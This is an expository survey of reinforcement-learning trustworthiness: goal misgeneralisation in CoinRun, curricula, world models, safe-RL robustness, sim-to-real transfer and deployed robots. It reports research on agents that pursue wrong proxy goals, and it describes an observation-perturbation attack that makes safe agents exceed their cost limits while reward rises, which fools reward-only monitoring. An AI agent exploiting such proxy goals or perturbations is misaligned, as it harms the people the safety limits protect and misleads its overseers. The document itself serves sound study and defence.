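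The distinction matters because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a capable one can use its skills to reach much worse outcomes. Suppose the delivery desk is next to a red door in every training warehouse, but in a new warehouse the red door leads to a loading dock. An incompetent robot would get lost, but a capable robot that has learned to look for red doors would drive every parcel off the dock.

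Success rates can hide this failure because an agent can reach the goal by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent on its way to the end of a level often runs into the moved coin. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and the difference may mean only that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

It can also be hard to identify which wrong goal an agent has learned. PPO trains one network to choose actions and another to predict the return. Langosco and colleagues altered CoinRun so that the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level. The acting network took the agent through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the predicting network gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. Two parts of the same agent had therefore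 learned different substitutes for the coin.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Neither the agent nor a person in its place could have learned from the training whether colour or shape mattered. Whether going for the gem was a mistake depends on which of the two the designer intended.

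This resembles the uncertainty in the guessing game, but here the uncertainty is about what earns reward. An agent that allowed for either the coin or the wall being the source of reward could touch the coin on its way to the wall, and would lose little if the coin turned out not to matter. Ordinary training does not reward this caution, because the coin and the wall are always together.

Varying the training levels can fix the problem, and sometimes a small change is enough. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But agents that had learned to look for cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on that location until the cheese's position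 varied over quite a large area. The standard agent in *CoinRun* had trained on 100,000 levels and still showed little sign of seeking the coin, so what varies can matter more than how many levels there are. The designer has to work out in advance which feature the agent might mistake for the goal.

### Choosing what to vary

Domain randomisation is the simplest way to add variety, and engineers often use it for robots trained in simulation. They randomly vary the simulator's settings, including masses, friction, delays, lighting and camera positions. They hope that the real environment will fall within the range the agent trained on.

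A single policy may have to compromise more as the range of conditions it must handle widens. A robot moving at 2 metres per second needs about 0.34 metres to stop if the coefficient of friction is 0.6, and about 1.02 metres if it is 0.2. If it cannot tell which floor it is on, it must allow 1.02 metres everywhere. Telling the agent the friction could help, but *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which giving agents this kind of information directly did not always help. The true friction is also often unavailable outside the simulator.

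Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error, so researchers have developed methods that choose the training contexts automatically. In one that Xu and colleagues describe, training starts with easy environments and becomes harder only when the agent reaches a minimum score. PAIRED, from 2020, trains a second program, a kind of teacher, to build environments in which the agent has high regret:

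Regret(c) = max_π J(π, c) − J(π_now, c)

π_now is the agent's current policy, so regret is how much more the best possible policy would earn in context c. That best return is unknown, so PAIRED trains another agent and uses its score as an estimate. If the second agent earns 10 in a maze and the first earns 2, the estimated regret is 8. A maze that the first agent has mastered has a regret of zero, and so does a maze with no way out, because no policy could do better there. The teacher therefore avoids the impossible tasks that make ordinary adversaries useless for training. However, if a maze has a way out that neither agent can find, the estimate is also zero, and the teacher has no reason to set that maze.

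Prioritised level replay, a later method, needs no teacher. It draws levels at random, records them, and most often replays those with the largest prediction errors and those it has not used for a while. The error at each step is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the agent's estimate of its future return. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a related method that chooses the environment and the opponent together, and another that uses regret to find situations in which trained football-playing agents do badly.

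All these methods require control over the training environment, and they can only choose among contexts that the environment can produce. If the simulator always puts the coin at the end, a curriculum cannot train the agent with the coin anywhere else. Xu and colleagues add that little theory explains how or why curricula work.

### Learning to adapt

Meta-learning prepares an agent to learn quickly in a new context. MAML, one of the best-known methods, searches for starting weights from which a few updates on a new task produce a good policy. Other methods keep the weights fixed after training and give the network a memory, so that it can adapt during an episode. A robot with such a memory could brake gently once on an unfamiliar floor, judge the friction from how far it slid, and then allow the right stopping distance.

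The agent needs some experience of the new environment before it performs well there, and getting that experience may be unsafe. Kirk and colleagues note that even an agent that keeps learning after deployment must be reasonably good from the start to be safe to deploy. In high-stakes uses, experts may also have to repeat expensive checks after every change to the weights. Another limit is that an agent learns to adapt to the kinds of difference it met in training. If friction varied but the delivery desk was always by the red door, the robot would have no reason to learn to check where the desk is.

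DeepMind tried to overcome this by training agents on a wide variety of tasks. Its 2021 XLand project generated a vast range of three-dimensional games that differed in terrain, objects, goals and other players. The trained agents could make progress in games they had never played, including some that people had designed, such as hide-and-seek. AdA, from 2023, combined a later version of XLand with meta-learning and memory. It could work out how to do a new task over a few attempts without changing its weights.

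These projects are the strongest evidence from this line of work that generalisation improves with the range of training tasks. But the new tasks shared physics, controls and most of their building blocks with the training tasks. Extending the approach to the real world would require simulators roughly as varied as the real world. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) cites both projects in arguing that the lack of such simulators is what holds back attempts to produce more general intelligence by training in simulation.

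### Practising inside a world model

Güzel and colleagues propose learning a simulator from recordings. This simulator, called a world model, predicts what the agent will see after each action, so the agent can practise on its predictions. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million steps of expert, mediocre and random play on 200 levels, then trained an image generator to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions. The agent trained only on short imagined episodes that started from recorded frames. They used prioritised level replay to choose which starting frames to repeat.

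The table gives average scores on new levels over three training runs. For each game, the second column shows the score of the best of six methods that learn directly from the recordings.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random practice | World model, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
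| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Güzel and colleagues report improvements of 17% to 48% over the best method without a world model. Their 35% figure for Maze seems too high, since the scores imply 25%, but the advantage is consistent. Nearly all of the gain came from the curriculum, because with random practice (the middle column) the world model scored roughly the same as the methods without one. The scores also left plenty of room for improvement. A coin is worth 10 points in CoinRun, so a score of 6.20 means the agent got the coin in about 62% of new levels.

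The new levels came from the same generator as the recorded ones, which is the easiest of the three cases. A world model may be much less reliable elsewhere. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, warns that simulators learned from data are only approximately right and can be badly wrong about situations the data doesn't cover.

*Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, October 2026) shows that even a small change can cause problems. Mesbah and Wu trained two kinds of world model in one room of a simple grid world, then tested them in three other rooms with no further learning, repeating the experiment with six random seeds. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward one cell. These actions worked the same way in every room, so a model that had learned what "forward" does should have been able to use that knowledge anywhere.

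The model's accuracy in the new rooms depended on what it observed. When it received the agent's coordinates and direction, its prediction errors grew, especially as the coordinates moved further outside the range used in training. When it received the direction and the distances to the nearest obstacles instead, its predictions stayed much more accurate. When it received both the coordinates and the distances, its accuracy was in between.

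The rooms had different layouts, so Mesbah and Wu also shifted the training room by 26 or 39 cells without changing anything inside it. The models that used coordinates still did worse. The room was 13 cells wide, about a twelfth of the full range of coordinates. Within the room, a network could learn that "forward" leads from cell 5 to cell 6 without learning that "forward" adds one to any coordinate.

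A model that learns its own internal representation of what it observes, as TD-MPC does, may still not discover which information carries over to other rooms. Mesbah and Wu trained simple classifiers in the original room to read the agent's direction from TD-MPC's representation, and found that the classifiers did not always work in the other rooms. The model had not reliably separated the direction the agent was facing from the room it was in.

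The distances made the task easier than usual because they do not change when the whole room moves. Mesbah and Wu call them an "optimistic reference" and expect real observations to mix useful and misleading information, as the combined version did. Their results show that a world model can fail to transfer even when the rules stay the same. But they measured only errors in predicting a single step, not how much reward an agent would lose by relying on those predictions, and they have yet to test larger models such as DreamerV3.

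## Does closing one gap help or hurt the others?

Xu and colleagues hypothesise that safety, robustness and generalisation overlap, so progress on one can bring progress on another. They also suggest that improving any of them may reduce ordinary task performance. A safety limit may keep the agent away from states where it could get more reward. Training against disturbances may smooth the policy so much that it stops reacting to differences that matter. A policy that must handle many tasks may do each one less well, because its network has limited capacity.

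### What follows from the definitions

Part of the overlap between robustness and generalisation follows from their definitions. Suppose the warehouse robot may have to work on dry or wet floors. Its robustness depends on its return on the worst floor, and its generalisation on its average return on unfamiliar floors. An average is never lower than the worst case, so a robot that gets a return of at least 3 on every floor will average at least 3 on any mixture of them.

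The robust policy still may not be the best one on average. In the earlier example, the level route is the robust choice, with a return of 3 every day, but the ramp averages 3.4 if one day in ten is wet. A policy with a good average return can also do badly on its worst day.

Safety adds a second quantity, cost, alongside reward. Keeping cost within a limit in the training environment does not show that it will stay within that limit in any other, so experiments have to test whether safety survives a change of conditions.

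### Safe agents that misread their surroundings

The best safe policy for the warehouse robot took the staff walkway (policy A) on half of its shifts and used its full cost limit of 25 seconds. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that whenever some unsafe policy earns more than the best safe one, the best safe policy sits exactly on the cost limit, provided that the agent can mix policies as the coin-tossing robot does. This leaves no margin for error. If a faulty sensor leads the robot to take the walkway on 60% of shifts, its reward rises from 8 to 8.4 and its cost from 25 to 28 seconds, which is over the limit.

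The rise in reward is itself a warning sign, because no safe policy earns more than 8. Any sensor fault that lifts the robot's average reward above 8 must also push its cost over the limit. Liu and colleagues based an attack on this. At each step, the attacker considers all the observations within a small distance of the true one and shows the agent whichever leads to the action with the highest estimated return. Someone monitoring only the reward would think the agent was doing unusually well.

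They tested the attack on agents trained with a Lagrangian method to control a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the "run" tasks, the robot earns reward for speed but must stay below a speed limit and between two boundaries. In the "circle" tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends outside the safe region. The last two columns are for agents trained under the same attack.

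| Task | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Reward, attacked | Cost, attacked | Attack-trained: reward, no attack | Attack-trained: cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 | 0.2 | 625 | 184 | 498 | 0.0 |
| Drone, run | 346 | 0.0 | 359 | 79 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant, run | 703 | 1.3 | 714 | 121 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 1.3 | 296 | 89 | 275 | 1.7 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 4.6 | 122 | 20 | 358 | 2.4 |
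| Ant, circle | 187 | 4.5 | 232 | 81 | 123 | 3.0 |

The attack made every agent much less safe. In four of the six tasks it also raised the agent's reward, as the theory predicts. In the other two the reward fell sharply, so the attack is sometimes easier to notice than the argument implies. Because the attacker uses estimates of the agent's future return, these figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary sensor noise, such as dust on a lens.

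Robust reward did not reliably mean robust safety. An older attack, which changes the agent's actions as much as possible, lowered the reward but was much less effective at raising the cost, probably because an agent that can barely do its task may never get near the danger. A standard defence, which penalises the policy for reacting to small changes in its observations, reduced the attacked car's cost in the run task from 184 to 12. With the ant, it preserved the reward but left the cost at 123, compared with 121 for the undefended agent.

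Training under the attack restored most of the safety, but the agents then earned between 11% and 49% less reward when they were not under attack. Some loss is expected, because an agent needs a margin to absorb errors. If a fault could add 20 percentage points to the warehouse robot's use of the walkway, the robot can plan to use it on only 30% of shifts, and its reward on fault-free days falls from 8 to 7.2.

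### Safety with new patients

A change of environment can do similar damage without an attacker. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight safe-RL algorithms in a simulator where an agent recommends insulin doses and meals to people with diabetes. They trained each algorithm on one simulated patient per group and tested it on nine others. The groups covered three age ranges and three combinations of diabetes type and treatment.

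The main measure was the share of time a patient's blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The targets were more than 80% of the time in this range and a score below 5 on a separate risk index. Seven of the algorithms met both targets, on average, with the patients they had trained on. None met either target with new patients, whose time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time for both sets of patients.

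Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts how the patient's glucose would respond to each likely recommendation and makes the agent less likely to choose the dangerous ones. The shield treats 80 as the lower limit to allow for prediction errors. If there is a 95% chance that the prediction is never more than 10 too high, a recommendation that passes has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose at 70 or above. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield raised one Lagrangian agent's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 93%. The predictor adjusts to each patient using their recent readings, so better generalisation in one component made the whole system safer.

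The shield never rules out a dangerous recommendation entirely. It also stops checking predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, a range that includes the limit of 70 it is supposed to protect, because small errors there made it overreact. Gains were smaller in some groups, and for patients without a pump, three of the algorithms produced more variable glucose with the shield than without it.

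Training on one patient is an extreme case, and training on more varied patients might have narrowed the gap. The study also cannot show whether safety transfers less well than skill, because keeping glucose in range is both the agent's task and its safety requirement.

### Does skill transfer better than safety?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They trained one "student" program to copy a teacher that ignores safety and another to copy a teacher that does the same tasks safely, then measured how closely each student matched its teacher on new tasks.

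A safety constraint can make generalisation harder because a small change in the task may then require a large change in behaviour. Suppose a robot delivers to two desks that stand side by side, with a staff walkway between them. If the robot can drive anywhere, its routes to the two desks are almost identical, so learning one is good preparation for the other. If it must not cross the walkway, the two routes might go round the building in opposite directions.

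Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for linear systems, which follow the rule

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

Here xₜ is how far the system is from its target, uₜ is the controller's correction and wₜ is a disturbance. A matrix Q defines the task by specifying how much each kind of deviation matters, and a fixed matrix R sets the penalty for corrections. For each Q, control theory gives an ordinary controller, which performs best on average, and a "safe" one, which performs best under the worst disturbances. The theorem concerns how sharply each controller changes as Q changes, measured by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of the change in the controller to the change in the task.

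Suppose a one-dimensional system's next deviation is 0.1x + u + w, where x is the current deviation, u is the correction and w is the disturbance, and corrections have a penalty weight of 1. When the task's weight q is small, the ordinary controller corrects by about 0.1q times the deviation, and the safe one by about 1.1q times. The ordinary controller does little because nine-tenths of any deviation disappears by itself. The safe controller also corrects in advance for another disturbance in the same direction, so its correction changes about 11 times as much when q changes.

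For larger systems, under some technical conditions, the theorem states that

Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / [ ‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖) ] × Lip(ordinary)

The double bars denote the size of a matrix, and α, which is at most 1, measures how well the extreme directions of A, B and R line up. In one set of simulations, ‖B‖ was 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ was 1 and α was 0.9, which makes the multiplier 0.243/‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe controller must be at least 4.9 times as sensitive to the task as the ordinary one. If ‖A‖ is 0.35, the multiplier is 0.7, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe controller is more sensitive. In the simulations, the safe controller was always more sensitive, even when the multiplier fell below 1.

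The theorem supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. It uses "safety" to mean withstanding disturbances, which most of the RL literature calls robustness, and it does not cover limits on where the system may go. Sensitivity is also only an indirect measure of difficulty of learning. In the one-dimensional example, the safe correction is about 11 times as large for every small q, which makes it more sensitive but no harder to learn relative to its size.

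The experiments are better evidence because they measure errors relative to the size of the teacher's actions and include forbidden regions. The first five rows below show squared relative errors multiplied by 10,000, and the last two show the percentage of actions that differ from the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
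| Linear system | withstands disturbances | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Quadcopter | ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Quadcopter | avoids forbidden regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Customer records | ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records | follows safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |

The quadcopter, a simulated drone with four rotors, had to fly to a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and the other coped with pushes of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. On new targets, the safe teachers' students made errors six to eight times as large as those of the unsafe teacher's student. However, these errors measure how far a student's actions differ from its teacher's, and a student can deviate a little without entering a forbidden cube.

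In the last setting, a small language model learned to create and update customer records by copying GPT-5.2. The safe teacher had instructions, for example, to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number without ten digits. The unsafe teacher's student did almost as well on new kinds of task as on familiar ones, whereas the error rate of the safe teacher's student rose by more than nine percentage points on the new kinds.

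This result is less worrying than it looks, for two reasons. First, the student had to infer the safety rules from examples, but in practice a company could include them in the model's instructions, as the researchers did for the teacher. Second, the error rate counts any action whose text differs from the teacher's, so a correct warning in different words counts as a failure. Only the safe teacher had to give such warnings. All the students learned by imitation, so the experiments don't show whether agents that learn safety from rewards and costs would show the same difference.

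### When trustworthiness costs performance

Some of the loss that Xu and colleagues predict is unavoidable. A cost limit rules out some policies, which is why the warehouse robot's best reward falls from 10 to 8. Preparing for several possible environments can force a similar loss. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that the best policy for the expected dynamics can do roughly as badly as an arbitrary policy if the true dynamics differ. If no single policy is best in both cases, a robot that must commit to one will earn less than the best possible reward in at least one case.

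How much performance a controller must give up for robustness depends on the system and on how robustness is defined. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) notes that performance and robustness go together for the ordinary linear controller but often conflict elsewhere. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) finds a conflict even in linear systems when the controller must protect against worst-case disturbances. The conflict arises in the one-dimensional example because the safe controller makes corrections 11 times as large as necessary in calm conditions.

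Other losses are avoidable in principle. A 20-centimetre error in a distance sensor hardly matters to a robot three metres from a wall, because the best action is the same with or without the error. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that if the best action is unaffected by such errors in every state, the ordinary best policy is also the most robust one, and argues that exceptions are rare in practice.

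Yet standard robust training lowers performance a great deal. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and robust training on four simulated robots. The table gives returns without attacks and under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: worst attack | Robust training: no attack | Robust training: worst attack |
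|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced the return without attacks by between 32% and 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the search for a policy. Training improves a policy in small steps, and a very strong adversary creates many points at which no small step helps, so training gets stuck at a policy that is robust but performs poorly. Their method, which varies the adversary's strength, did better both with and without attacks. That supports their explanation, but some of the loss may still be unavoidable, because disturbances of the size they used could sometimes change the best action.

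A robot can also lose less if it can switch between policies. If it could tell wet days from dry ones, it could take the ramp on dry days, for a return of 4, and the level route on wet days, for a return of 3. Its average return would be 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9, which is higher than either route gives alone. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) applies the same idea to attacks on observations. It trains a small set of policies, none of which is worse than another under every attack, and the agent learns during deployment which one to use. This improved results both with and without attacks. The set has to be small because the paper proves that adapting efficiently among all possible policies is too hard in general.

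When a trade-off remains, designers can limit it. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) ranks the goals so that the agent becomes as robust as it can while losing no more than a set amount of reward. If the warehouse robot may lose 10% of the ramp's dry-day return of 4, it must earn at least 3.6, so it has to keep using the ramp. If it may lose 25%, it can switch to the level route.

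Greater network capacity may largely remove this trade-off. In the CoinRun experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, adding training levels made the simple network noticeably worse at the levels it trained on, but hardly affected the deeper one.

In other cases, two properties improve together. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, trained agents on a collection of simulated dynamics, giving more weight to those that the current policy handled badly. They report better robustness to uncertain dynamics and better performance under dynamics outside the training range. These two properties overlap by definition, so the result supports a general link less strongly than a joint gain in, say, safety and generalisation would.

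### One problem or three?

Closing one gap does not always help with the others. The defence that preserved the ant's reward left it as unsafe as before, and agents that met their safety targets with one patient missed them with the next. These results suggest that trustworthiness is not a single problem, but the gaps are related, because the agents in both cases failed when conditions differed from those in training.

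Robustness and generalisation concern the conditions in which an agent must perform well, either the worst it might face or new ones on average. Safety concerns what the agent must achieve in those conditions, since it adds a limit on cost to the pursuit of reward. An agent therefore needs testing on both reward and cost, in its training conditions, in new ones and in the worst ones. Few methods attempt the hardest combination, which is to keep cost within a limit in the worst case. In Chen and colleagues' library of robust algorithms, only two, RAMU and SPiDR, aim to keep costs within a limit when conditions change.

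## How do these gaps limit real-world use?

Outside a simulator, all three gaps can matter at once, along with problems largely unrelated to them. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using RL in real products and machines. The table sorts them by gap, with the warehouse robot as the example.

| Obstacle | For the warehouse robot | Related gap |
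|---|---|---|
| Limits that the agent must rarely or never break | It must keep away from people | Safety |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Its motors wear out, and it has no sensor for wear | Robustness and generalisation |
| Delays | It brakes a moment after it decides to | Robustness, if the delay differs from training |
| Learning only from old records | It has logs from the previous controller but may not experiment | Generalisation, if the logs cover few situations |
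| Little data from the real system | Every practice delivery takes minutes | None |
| Very many possible observations and actions | It steers by camera | None |
| Unclear or conflicting goals | Managers want speed, low energy use and little wear | None |
| Decisions against the clock | It must choose an action many times a second | None |
| Operators who want explanations | Staff ask why it stopped | None |

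Five of the nine challenges fall outside the three gaps, so closing the gaps would not by itself make RL easy to use. Generalisation has no row because Dulac-Arnold and colleagues assume that the agent will usually learn on the system it will run. They argue that good simulators are rare and that some systems, such as a data centre's cooling plant, are too complex to model properly. An agent that learns on the real system has less need to generalise to a new one, but it has to be safe from the first day.

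Even writing down the safety limits can be difficult. Operators often leave limits unstated because they take them for granted, and the records of a well-run plant contain few violations that could teach an agent what to avoid.

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) then measured the combined effect of several obstacles. They trained agents on four simulated tasks while adding delays, noise, faulty sensors, irrelevant inputs and, in most tasks, small changes to the robot's body. In the "easy" version, for example, actions and observations each arrived three time steps late. The table shows the average return of D4PG, one of their two algorithms, on tasks where a perfect score is about 1,000.

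| Task | Nothing added | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Walk on two legs | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Walk on four legs | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Walk as a humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

The agents did nearly as well as usual when they faced any one of the easy difficulties alone. With all of them together, the humanoid lost 89% of its score, even though the test did not include safety limits. These were ordinary algorithms from 2018 that were not designed to handle such problems. But the strongest robust algorithms that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 also lost more than half of their score when several disturbances occurred together.

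### From a simulator to a robot hand

A good simulator supplies as much data as the computers can generate, and crashes in it do no physical damage. But the policy must then work on a physical machine that the simulator imitates imperfectly, and engineers call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

One of the best-documented examples is a five-fingered robot hand that OpenAI trained to solve a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) explains that ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The RL policy, trained entirely in simulation, had to move the fingers to turn the cube as required without dropping it.

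A real cube is hard to simulate because small plastic tabs hold its pieces together, the pieces rub against one another, and a face that is slightly out of line can lock the others. Akkaya and colleagues used a form of domain randomisation that sets its ranges automatically, rather than trying to match these properties exactly. Training started in a single simulated environment, and the ranges widened as the policy succeeded. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (it is 9.8 on Earth) and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

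They compared this with manually chosen ranges on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another. The score is the average number of successes in a row, up to 50.

| Ranges | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulator score barely helped to tell these policies apart. After the same training time, the hand-picked ranges gave a slightly better score than the automatic ones in simulation, but a far worse one on the robot. Small changes to the hardware may also have mattered a lot. An older policy had averaged 18.8 successes on the robot, but averaged 4.0 when the researchers ran it again after modifying the hand.

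The separate network that estimated the cube's position from camera images had a sim-to-real gap too. When it was trained without randomised images, its estimate of which way the cube was facing was off by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

The researchers tested each policy on the Rubik's cube in ten trials, all using the same thorough scramble. The full sequence took 43 steps, with 26 face turns and 17 flips of the cube. They also recorded how often the hand got at least halfway.

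| Ranges | Source of face angles | Halfway (22 steps) | Whole sequence (43 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks of training | sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months of training | sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, months of training | cameras | 20% | 0% |

Getting halfway amounts to solving a cube that needs 15 turns. Almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 turns, so the 20% success rate is close to a worst case. That rate also comes from only two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%.

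The difference between 60% and 20% comes largely from the length of the task, since a policy that is good at each step can still fail often over many steps. If every step were equally risky, a hand that finished 43 steps 20% of the time would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time (0.963^43 ≈ 0.2). To finish 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.9% of the time.

The hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early on, and the researchers suggest that it had not yet gathered enough information about how that particular cube behaved. The policy had a memory, and tests in simulation support the idea that it used this memory to adapt. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, flips slowed down again and then sped back up. They also tied some of the real hand's fingers together, put a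 rubber glove on it and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand had not been trained under any of these conditions but could still make several turns in each, though the researchers did not measure its success rate.

### Two successes and their settings

RL has done much better where engineers could make training conditions closely match those of real use. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* by Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), a drone called Swift raced three human champions on a real course with seven gates. It won 5 of 9 races against one, 4 of 7 against another and 6 of 9 against the third. Its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time.

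Swift's policy trained in simulation, and its first flights on the real course showed where the simulator was wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues used motion-capture cameras to record the drone's exact position and compared this with its own sensor readings and the simulator's predictions. They added the differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. RL was also only part of the system, as conventional algorithms and a separate network worked out the drone's position from its camera, its motion sensors and a map of the course.

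The simulator therefore had to be accurate for only one drone on one course. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the course looks different than it did in training, for instance because the light has changed. People handle such changes easily and can also carry on after a crash, which Swift never learned to do. Of Swift's ten defeats, four involved hitting the other drone and four hitting a gate. Swift did not take its opponent into account and flew just as fast when it had a safe lead. A collision in about a third of races is acceptable in a sport where crashes usually only break a drone, but it would be unacceptable for a delivery service.

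The other success comes from nuclear fusion research. A tokamak uses magnetic coils to hold an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, away from its walls. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent in simulation to control all the coils, then used it on a research tokamak in Lausanne. Engineers normally design several separate controllers for the coils.

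The setting was favourable here too. Physicists know the relevant equations well enough to build a useful simulator. A conventional controller formed the plasma, and the agent took over once the plasma was stable. Each experiment lasted a few seconds at most, and losing the plasma usually meant losing only that experiment. Later projects have tackled harder parts of the problem. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to steer a plasma away from a disturbance that can end an experiment abruptly. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) worked on shutting a plasma down safely even when predictions of its behaviour are somewhat wrong. All of this work used experimental machines with specialists in attendance, so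 it is weak evidence of how such agents would perform in a power station that runs for months.

*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) lists four conditions under which deep RL works best: a well-defined environment, a clear reward that is hard to game, quick and plentiful feedback, and a lot of computing power. According to the paper, real problems rarely meet all four. Drone racing and plasma control came close because each had a good simulator and a measurable goal.

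Companies were also using RL by then. Whittlestone and colleagues mention that Facebook used it to choose notifications, Google to cool its data centres and J.P. Morgan to trade electronically. A badly chosen notification does little harm, and a data centre warms up slowly enough for someone to step in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) surveys real-world successes and finds many, but each concerned a particular skill. The survey leaves combining these skills in one robot to future work.

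### What 96% means in a factory

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable model for controlling robots. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot running the model did a trial job on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

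If the figure refers to single picks, a robot that makes 1,000 picks a day will fail about 40 times. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, that is 80 minutes of work. The failures also add up within a container, as they did with the Rubik's cube. If a container takes ten brackets and each pick has an independent 4% chance of failing, only 66% of containers will be filled correctly the first time. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the robot detects its mistakes. A dropped bracket delays the work by a few seconds if the robot picks up another, but a wrong bracket that goes undetected could stop the line.

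The 96% is also uncertain. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked. If it succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%, or 5 to 137 failures a day. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 29 to 54 failures a day.

Success on other tasks varied widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts (up from 0% for the earlier model), moved a mug from a hook to a table in 75% (up from 29%), and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% (up from 0%). The 96% factory result comes from one job in a fixed setting, and nobody should expect the same robot to match it in an unfamiliar kitchen.

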